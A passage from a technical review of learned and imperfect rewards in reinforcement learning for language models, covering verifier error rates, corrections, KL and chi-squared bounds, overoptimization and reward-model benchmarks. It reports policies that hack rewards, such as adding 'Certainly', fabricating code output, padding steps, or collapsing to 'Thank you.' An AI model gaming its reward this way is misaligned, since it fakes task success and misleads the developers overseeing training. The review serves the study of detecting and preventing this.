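A learned reward becomes a yes/no judge once a developer picks a threshold. Each threshold gives one point on the ROC curve, and J is the height of that point above the diagonal, where the judge would accept correct and incorrect traces equally often. In the bakery example, the correct traces score 0.9 and 0.6, and the incorrect ones score 0.8 and 0.3. J is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.9, drops to 0 at 0.8, where the judge also accepts the tidy wrong trace, and returns to 0.5 at 0.6.

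GRPO uses the scores themselves, so no single threshold describes the training signal. For scores between 0 and 1, the average of J over all thresholds in that range equals the average reward of correct traces minus that of incorrect traces. In the bakery example, J is 0.5 for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6 and between 0.8 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere, so its average is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which matches the difference in average rewards, 0.75 − 0.55. A developer can therefore measure this difference within each problem and use it in place of J. If it is negative, the update favours incorrect traces on average.

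### Errors that the policy can learn to repeat

The derivation assumed that all incorrect traces are equally likely to be accepted. This is rarely true of learned rewards, because they tend to overrate particular kinds of incorrect trace.

Suppose a policy writes correct traces 50% of the time, tidy wrong ones 5% of the time and muddled wrong ones 45% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of the correct traces, all of the tidy wrong ones and none of the muddled ones. Its false positive rate is 10%, so J is high, at 0.7. But the mean reward is 0.45, and correct traces score 0.35 above it on average while tidy wrong ones score 0.55 above it, so the update reinforces a tidy wrong trace more strongly, on average, than a correct one. If tidy wrong traces replace the muddled ones, the false positive rate reaches 100% and J falls to −0.2, even though the judge has not changed.

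Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this kind of failure deliberately. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and altered a correct checker in different ways. Random errors delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also delayed it, and the policy learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers that were close to the right one stopped progress early. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, which left little to learn from.

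Two other checkers accepted any response that contained a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the policy added a polite opening to mostly sound working. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic it needed. Egashira and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers on only one side of the true value caused collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a plateau despite a higher error rate, so the initial error rate could not predict the outcome.

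### A test suite with natural errors

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. MBPP's original test suites have about three tests per task and accept some wrong programs every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or about 100 extra tests per task as the reward, with five runs of each. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance.

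The leaky tests did little measurable harm to the policy overall. On held-out tasks, the policy trained with the extra tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout. That share also showed no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, though for one of them a modest rise could have gone undetected.

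This only partly agrees with the prediction that errors don't take over when J is positive. Rad and colleagues predict that wrong programs should die out, but their share clearly declined in only one of the three models. Zhang's explanation is that right and wrong programs earn the same reward if they pass, so nothing pushes the policy from one to the other. In the earlier example, by contrast, the tidy wrong traces took over because the judge accepted them more often than correct ones.

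The average also doesn't show that many programs with real bugs were rewarded. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.6% had real bugs, after earlier rounds of the audit had put the figure at 68.8% and 59.9%. The others had mostly failed because of faults in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so a developer who counts every disagreement between two checkers as a bug will overestimate the problem.

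The errors were concentrated on tasks that Zhang could identify before training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and measured what share of them failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of bad rewards during training. On tasks that this audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

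### Where the studies agree and conflict

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends more on whether the policy can find and repeat an error than on how often the reward is wrong. This explains several results that seem to conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with random errors that affected whole groups of traces. Performance stayed within about one point of the clean result at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Other work in the review used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, which lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, so they don't average out.

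Some results don't fit the J model even when the errors are random:

- Flipping 10% of rewards gives J = 0.8 whether the flips affect whole groups or single traces. But in the review's account of Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping single traces at this rate cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, far more than flipping whole groups.
- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. J was still 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.
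- Entirely random rewards, with J = 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is GRPO's clipping rule, benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data, or the strength of the model.

A positive J is therefore good evidence that training will start in the right direction, but it doesn't guarantee a better policy.

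### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

For the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.3, an accepted trace now earns 1.4 and a rejected one −0.6. Correct traces average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as with a perfect checker. The correction also adds noise, because dividing by a small J magnifies every random error.

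The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which is 0.2 here. It multiplies the update by 0.2 for an accepted trace and by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for a rejected one. These weights average 0 over correct traces and −0.5 over incorrect ones, so the expected update only pushes the policy away from incorrect traces.

Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections, because each only shifts or rescales a yes/no reward. Cai and colleagues therefore apply them after the point where GRPO would standardize the rewards, and don't divide by the group's standard deviation.

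They estimated the false negative rate during training by sending 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to a small language model for a second opinion. Combining these second opinions with the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone, across four models. Using the small language model directly as the reward was worse than using the checker for all four. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labeled data, and their correction raised mathematics scores by as much as 6.7 points.

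Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. Without a correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for every format. The forward correction raised accuracy to 31.9%. But the false positive rate was the same for all formats, so the policy had no format to exploit. Neither correction can solve the problem of tidy but wrong traces, because both treat all accepted traces alike. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

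### What to report before training

An audit should measure J on the policy's own traces and report it separately for each type of problem. If J is 0.9 on four fifths of the problems and −0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.7, but training would probably make the policy worse on the remaining fifth.

The developer should also calculate J within each problem before averaging. In the earlier case, the policy solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. A judge that accepts every trace on the easy problems and none on the hard ones has a pooled TPR of 0.75 and a pooled FPR of 0.125. Its pooled J is 0.625, but J is zero within every problem.

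Each estimate of J needs an error bar. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect traces, and true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the 95% interval is about ±0.12, or wider if many of the traces share a problem. If a small sample gives a J of 0.1, the true value could easily be negative. Gupta and Joshi recommend also reporting the false positive and false negative rates, since training with two judges that have the same J can produce very different policies.

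Finally, the developer should compare the average reward of each recurring kind of wrong trace with that of correct traces for the same problems. Any kind that scores higher than the correct traces is a warning, even if it is rare. Some of these faults may be easy to fix before training. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests.

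## How far checks made before training hold as the policy changes

The checks described so far all measure averages over traces from the policy before training. Training favours whatever the reward overrates, so a fault too rare to show up in those averages can come to dominate the trained policy's output.

Suppose a policy produces an unusual kind of incorrect trace once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model scores these traces 6 and all others 2. A sample of 8,000 traces would contain about eight of them. If half the sample is incorrect, those eight would lower AUROC by at most 0.002.

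In theoretical work, training usually means maximizing the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved:

KL = average over the trained policy's traces of log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability of a trace under the trained policy, and π₀ is its probability under the starting policy. The best policy for this objective multiplies each trace's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the odd traces grow from 0.1% to about 5% of the output. With β = 0.5, they grow to 75%.

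### A correlation that holds only at the start

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the starting policy. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than it started with. In one example, a traffic simulation, average speed was the proxy for short journeys, and the two correlate when people drive normally. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still.

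They also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let r be the correlation under the starting policy, and measure each reward's rise in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

rise in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [rise in learned reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the trained policy's traces.

In a hypothetical example, a policy is right half the time and a judge accepts half of its traces. Of the accepted traces, 77% are correct, compared with 23% of the rejected ones, so the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.54, the same as the highest value in the R-AIRL ablation. One trace in a hundred is tidy but wrong, and the judge accepts all of these. The table shows three policies that training might produce.

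| Trained policy | Accepted | Correct | KL | χ² | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes more of the accepted traces | 75% | 63.5% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Writes only accepted traces, in the original mix | 100% | 77% | 0.69 | 1 | 65% |
| Writes only accepted traces, half of them tidy but wrong | 100% | 39% | 1.97 | 24.5 | No guarantee |

The last two policies receive the same perfect reward from the same judge, but one is much better than the starting policy and the other is worse. A developer could not use any correlation measured before training to predict which to expect. The two policies can be distinguished by their divergence from the starting policy, and more sharply with χ² than with KL, because χ² grows in proportion to π/π₀ while KL grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

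The bound is hard to use with long reasoning traces. If training makes each token in a 200-token trace 5% more likely, the whole trace becomes about 17,000 times as likely (1.05²⁰⁰). When typical traces change this much, the χ² term is so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some cases the bound can never guarantee an improvement, even though a better policy exists.

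In practice, the bound can guide regularization. It suggests penalizing √χ² with a weight proportional to √(1 − r²), so that a less reliable reward gets a stronger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, with a small reward model as the learned reward and a larger one as the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Both penalized results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify without a checker.

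### Why low average error is not enough

A reward model that is very accurate before training can still have large errors on the trained policy's outputs. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set can only show how accurate a reward is on the kind of data the set contains, and that optimizing the reward necessarily changes the data. In the opening example, the reward model overrates the odd traces by at least 4 points. If the excess is exactly 4 and the model scores everything else correctly, its average error is only 0.004 before training, but 3 after training with β = 0.5.

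If training makes no trace more than c times as likely, the average size of the reward's error can grow at most c-fold. This bound is reassuring when c is 2, but it is too loose to be reassuring when c is 17,000.

Larger samples help, but they can still miss rare faults. If a sample of 8,000 independent traces contains no examples of a fault, that fault could still occur in up to about 0.04% of traces (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million traces, would include about 2,000 examples even if training never made the fault more common.

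### When a KL penalty fails

Developers commonly rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

In that case, a policy can gain as much average reward as it likes at almost no KL cost. It picks a high threshold t and raises the share of traces with errors above t to c/t. Each of those traces contributes at least t, so together they add at least c to the average reward. Here is the KL cost of adding 10 for two simple error distributions:

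| Chance of an error above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy writes ordinary traces at least 99% of the time, so the true quality of its output hardly changes while its learned reward rises sharply. With light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But this result requires that errors are independent of quality and that quality has no maximum. Learned rewards tend to overrate particular kinds of wrong trace, and correctness has a maximum, so light tails don't make a reasoning reward safe.

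Kwa and colleagues examined a reward's tail by scoring thousands of responses. They plotted the rewards in a histogram and in probability plots, which compare the sorted rewards with the values expected from a normal or an exponential distribution. A heavy tail curves upwards ever more steeply on the exponential plot. They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest rewards by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail is heavy, the estimate settles at a steady value as k changes.

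Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, a reward model for human preferences, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. The distribution of scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens was harder to classify. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that generating it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They found no good evidence of a heavy tail, but they measured the whole reward rather than its error.

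Heavy tails are probably a smaller threat to R-AIRL. Clipping caps its rewards, and GRPO caps its advantages at √15, or about 3.9, in a group of 16. Neither cap would have helped in the earlier judge example, where every reward was already 0 or 1.

### Distances between reward functions

One can also compare the learned reward directly with the true one, over a much wider range of behaviour than the starting policy's. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC for this. It removes the parts of each reward that can't affect which policy is best, then computes the correlation ρ between what remains. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

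The developer chooses the coverage distribution, the set of situations over which EPIC computes the correlation. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy loses when it is optimized for the learned reward instead of the true one. The limit is proportional to K, the largest factor by which any situation is more frequent under an optimized policy than in the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues later developed STARC, a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from above and below, for partly optimized policies as well as optimal ones. They show that EPIC provides neither bound under their measure of loss.

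These guarantees are of little direct use for language models. They require a true reward to compare with, which a developer has only where a checker exists. The factor K can also be extremely large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so a uniform distribution over them gives almost no probability to any sensible solution. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC tests learned rewards on inputs far from their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate.

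EPIC suggests a better version of the within-problem correlation check described earlier. If the reward is a single score for the whole trace, the two correlations differ only in which traces they use. A developer can add solutions from other policies to the check, along with padded, truncated, empty and irrelevant responses, so that a PRM that rewards "Thank you." would fail it before training begins.

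### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized the smaller models' scores and tracked the larger model's score.

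The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the true reward well:

best of n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward would peak at KL = 6.25, or the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

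Simple random noise can't explain the decline. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of normally distributed quality, a higher learned reward would always mean a higher true reward on average, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, keeping the policy at a smaller KL without raising the true reward reached at that KL.

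More training data for the reward model moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is now the allowed KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks harm. Ten times as much data raises log M by only 2.3, and going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by about 11%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward. Aouad and colleagues optimized by choosing or reweighting responses from a fixed policy, so the numbers may not carry over to GRPO.

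### What happens with reasoning rewards

With reasoning rewards, accuracy can fall much more suddenly than in these smooth curves, as in the run by Cheng and colleagues that ended in "Thank you." They also saw two failures that depended on how they converted step scores into advantages. When they summed the scores, the policy learned to write steps that discussed the problem without solving it. When they used a baseline that penalized solutions with more steps, the policy eventually put everything into one enormous step, so the PRM could no longer judge the solution step by step. Checking only the PRM's scores would miss both failures, because they come partly from the training method.

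Adding some known answers does not fully protect training either. Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined the PRM with a checker, and training collapsed at step 365. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes similar behaviour in other studies, where policies padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote very few steps, without becoming more accurate.

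R-AIRL shows a milder form of the problem. Fanconi and colleagues tracked the learned reward, the critic's accuracy and held-out pass@1 while training Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro. In some runs the learned reward rose without a lasting rise in pass@1, which they call reward–task decoupling. This decoupling was more common with denser rewards. They suggest that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes and makes the policy's reward noisier.

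The final results only partly fit this account. Pass@1 was 48.5% with sparse rewards, 50.6% with interval rewards and 43.8% with dense rewards, compared with 48.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 53.5% for training with a checker. The dense reward did worst, but the interval reward did slightly better than the sparse one. Fanconi and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so these figures probably understate the damage from decoupling late in training, and a developer who used the last checkpoint could have ended up with a worse policy.

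The critic's accuracy is also hard to interpret. If it falls towards 50%, the policy may have become so good that the critic finds no mistakes, or it may have learned to make mistakes that the critic can't detect. The learned reward would rise in both cases. Distinguishing between them requires testing the policy on held-out problems with known answers.

### Repeating the checks during training

The most direct response is to repeat the checks as the policy changes. Repeating a check on 8,000 traces every 500 steps would add about 3% more sampling to a run that generates 512 traces per step, as R1-Zero's did. But the PRM runs described earlier collapsed within 50 to 270 steps, so a check every 500 steps would come too late for runs like those.

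A smaller, more frequent check uses about as much compute. Sampling one trace for each of 500 held-out problems every 25 steps adds about 4% to the compute. This measures accuracy to within about ±4 points, which is enough to catch a collapse in accuracy but not a slow decline. The developer can pool several of these samples to look for slower changes, and run the full set of checks whenever the learned reward rises while accuracy stays flat.

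### Updating the reward model

Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new traces, as *DeepSeekMath* did. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and the reward model together. On several mathematics benchmarks, its policies beat those trained with a fixed reward model or with a rule-based checker.

R-AIRL updates its critic throughout training. After 250 warm-up steps for the critic, Fanconi and colleagues ran 400 policy updates with three critic updates for each one, drawing on the 50 most recent batches of traces. They explain that a critic trained only once per policy step falls behind the policy, which makes its rewards noisy and easier to hack. Reward and accuracy still decoupled, so frequent updates don't remove the need to measure accuracy.

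Updating the critic also puts the earlier checks out of date, because they tested a previous version. If the average reward rises between steps 100 and 300, the policy may have improved, or the critic may be giving higher scores to the same traces. Scoring one fixed set of labeled traces with the critic from each step would show how much the critic has changed.

### Reward models that output an uncertainty

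A reward model could instead output an uncertainty estimate, so that training can give less weight to uncertain scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. During training on preference pairs, the loss lowers s when the model ranks a pair correctly and raises it when the ranking is wrong.

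PURM's uncertainty u for a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 recent responses. For two distributions with s = 1, the overlap is 0.88 if their means are one point apart and 0.14 if they are four points apart. The policy then trains on

reward = μ − λu

with λ = 10 in the main experiment. Average uncertainty was 0.031 on familiar chat data and 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese, so it did respond to unfamiliar material.

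Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on conversational prompts and used a second reward model, trained on separate preference data, as a proxy for the true reward. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, reward hacking began around step 1,500. PURM delayed it until around step 3,000 and reached a higher peak, while averaging five ordinary reward models delayed it only slightly. The penalty accounted for most of PURM's benefit, since PURM without it (λ = 0) was only slightly better than the ordinary model. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

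The second reward model learned from the same kind of data as PURM, so it may share some of PURM's faults and miss hacking that exploits them. Because of how u is defined, the penalty can discourage responses with uncertain scores, but not those that PURM confidently overrates. If PURM gives a bad response a score eight points above all the others, with s = 1 throughout, the overlap is only 0.0003 and the penalty almost disappears. BetaPRM and BayesianPRM, the reasoning reward models described earlier that estimate uncertainty, have so far shown gains only in choosing answers, so it remains open whether an uncertainty penalty would delay hacking of a reasoning reward.

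## How well the checks have predicted the trained policy

The direct way to test a check is to apply it to several reward models, train a policy with each one, and see whether the reward models that scored best on the check produced the best policies. Few researchers have done this, because each data point requires a training run. Most of their studies concern general requests and human preferences, and the check is usually benchmark accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses.

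### Benchmark accuracy

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) measured reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and then used them to optimize Llama-3-instruct-8B. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could give policies of quite different quality. Accuracy predicted policy quality less well for PPO than for best-of-n selection, plausibly because best-of-n only chooses among responses the policy already writes.

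*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training. Looking only at top models narrows the range of scores, which tends to weaken a correlation but wouldn't be expected to reverse it on its own.

The newer benchmark *RewardBench 2* includes PPO experiments. Six of the reward models came from the same Tulu 8B family as the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. The correlation across the six is about 0.5, though differences this small could easily be noise. Other reward models, which came from a different family or had learned from different prompts, did well on the benchmark and at best-of-n selection but produced weaker policies in PPO. This fits Razin and colleagues' warning that accuracy can mislead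 when a benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those in training.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the ranking of the policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of the three benchmarks clearly predicted the ranking of the policies.

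### Two judges with similar scores

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing between two responses. They compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its response to a reference response from another model, and −1 otherwise. Both runs had a length limit.

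The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but performance collapsed during training when RRM-32B was the judge.

To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the judges' reasons. In one example, a user froze during a presentation, and the better response is the more sympathetic one, but a judge could pick it because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues call a correct choice made for the wrong reason "spurious correctness" and report it as a share of the judge's correct choices.

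| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model from Google, wrote a reference explanation for each pair and then decided whether the judge's explanation named the same decisive factors. On 53 examples that people also graded, its decisions matched theirs well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). The fidelity score combines both measurements:

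fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious share)

On HelpSteer3, this gives 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues report that fidelity predicted the policies' average scores far better than accuracy did, but the collapsed run strongly influences this result. The last two columns of the next table show the correlations recalculated for the six judges whose policy averages the paper lists, which leaves out RRM-32B.

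| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is still the better predictor when RRM-32B is excluded, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Accuracy mainly failed to flag the one judge that caused a collapse, arguably the case a developer most needs to catch.

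Better evidence comes from two judges that Lai and colleagues trained from the same eight-billion-parameter model on the same data. One was rewarded for every correct choice, and the other only when its explanation also matched the reference. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each benchmark, but fidelity on HelpSteer3 was 40.4% for the first and 47.8% for the second. Policies trained with the first judge averaged 57.6, and those trained with the second averaged 59.7. With a similar pair of 14-billion-parameter judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. However, training the 14-billion-parameter judge on correct choices alone lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks but slightly raised the resulting policy's average, from 59.1 with the untrained judge to 59.4.

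These results may not carry over to reasoning rewards. The gains were mostly on conversational benchmarks, and none of the six judges raised the policy's score on the 2025 AIME or on graduate-level science questions. A critic that outputs only a number also has no explanation to grade, and the closest equivalents to grading one are the corruption and error-location tests described earlier.

### Calibration and accuracy in R-AIRL

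The revised R-AIRL paper reports calibration and trained accuracy for the same runs, so it is tempting to use one to explain the other. Fanconi and colleagues obtained these results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K:

| Reward | AUROC | ECE | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 70.1% | 7.5% | 78.8% |
| Dense | 71.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% |

The two critics rank traces about equally well, but the policy trained with the badly calibrated critic solves half as many problems. This is weaker evidence that calibration predicts success than it seems, because Fanconi and colleagues measured each critic on its own policy's traces after the two had trained together, so the policy's accuracy affects the ECE.

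ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average score and success rate. Suppose both critics gave their policy's traces an average score of 0.83. The gap would be 0.83 − 0.788, or about 4 points, for the interval policy, and 0.83 − 0.384, or about 45 points, for the dense one. Two critics with the same average score could therefore differ in ECE by nearly as much as these two do, just because one policy ended up worse.

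The high ECE may still reflect a real problem. If the dense policy learned to write wrong traces that its critic scored highly, that would explain both the low accuracy and the high ECE. But in that case, the ECE would measure a failure that had already happened. Part of the dense critic's ECE may also come from converting averaged scores to probabilities.

Other R-AIRL results don't support a simple link either. In the ablation described earlier, the worst policy had the critic with the lowest ECE. With Llama3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the interval critic was better than the sparse critic at picking the best of 16 answers, although its ECE was about four times as high (39.7% against 9.8%).

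To test whether calibration predicts the trained policy's success, researchers would have to score the same starting policy's traces with several critics, freeze the critics, and train a policy with each, preferably several times. R-AIRL's critics keep changing during training, so its results cannot test this.

The October 2025 version allows a similar comparison for correlation with correctness. The table lists this correlation, the pass@1 of the R-AIRL policy, and the pass@1 after supervised fine-tuning on the same expert traces. The last column shows the variant that trained the critic with a Wasserstein loss.

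| Policy | Correlation with correctness | R-AIRL | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.33 | 32% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.27 | 49% | 55% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.14 | 51% | 54% | 58% |

The policy whose reward had the highest correlation with correctness performed worst, 23 points below supervised fine-tuning. The only R-AIRL policy that beat supervised fine-tuning with the usual loss had the second-lowest correlation. Four policies from two model families are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the correlations were measured after training. But these results don't support using correlation with correctness to choose between critics for different policies.

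The Wasserstein variant comes closer to a fair comparison because it changes the critic's loss and keeps the same policy and critic models. Fanconi and colleagues found that its rewards had heavy tails and separated correct from incorrect traces less well. Consistent with the weaker separation, pass@1 was lower than with the usual critic for three policies, but it was higher for Qwen2.5-3B, where the confidence intervals don't overlap. The usual critic's reward was only weakly related to correctness for that policy, so there may have been little separation to lose. The intervals also appear to include only uncertainty from the evaluation, so another training run might not reproduce the gain.

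### Improvement from random rewards

A rise in accuracy after training does not show that a learned reward is correlated with correctness, so it cannot replace the checks. In *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), described earlier, random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though random rewards have an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. A learned reward that produced the same improvement would have done no better than random rewards.

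Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which they argue amplifies habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which tends to help it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping, arguing that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also found that the bias from clipping was too small to carry a useful signal, and it found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

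*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, while Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

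*Reasoning or Memorization?* also reports that the base model does much worse when its prompts use the official chat format, so a starting accuracy measured in that format probably underestimates what the model could do before training. Some of the apparent gain could then come from learning the format. The instruction-tuned version of the model, which already knows the format, gained very little from the same training.

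Memorization may not explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training data that doesn't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, although this doesn't rule out overlap with the test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studied random rewards with another model, OLMo-2. Two versions of the model changed by different amounts when trained on the same traces with the same random rewards. In another experiment, training on prompts made of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied them. The paper concludes that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that the starting model can already produce in response to its prompt.

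Accuracy after training has to be compared with a suitable control, such as a run with random rewards, which shows how much of the improvement depends on information in the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor included such a run, and its very small gain makes the improvement from their calibrated reward much more convincing. Testing on a benchmark newer than the model reduces the risk that the model has memorized the answers.

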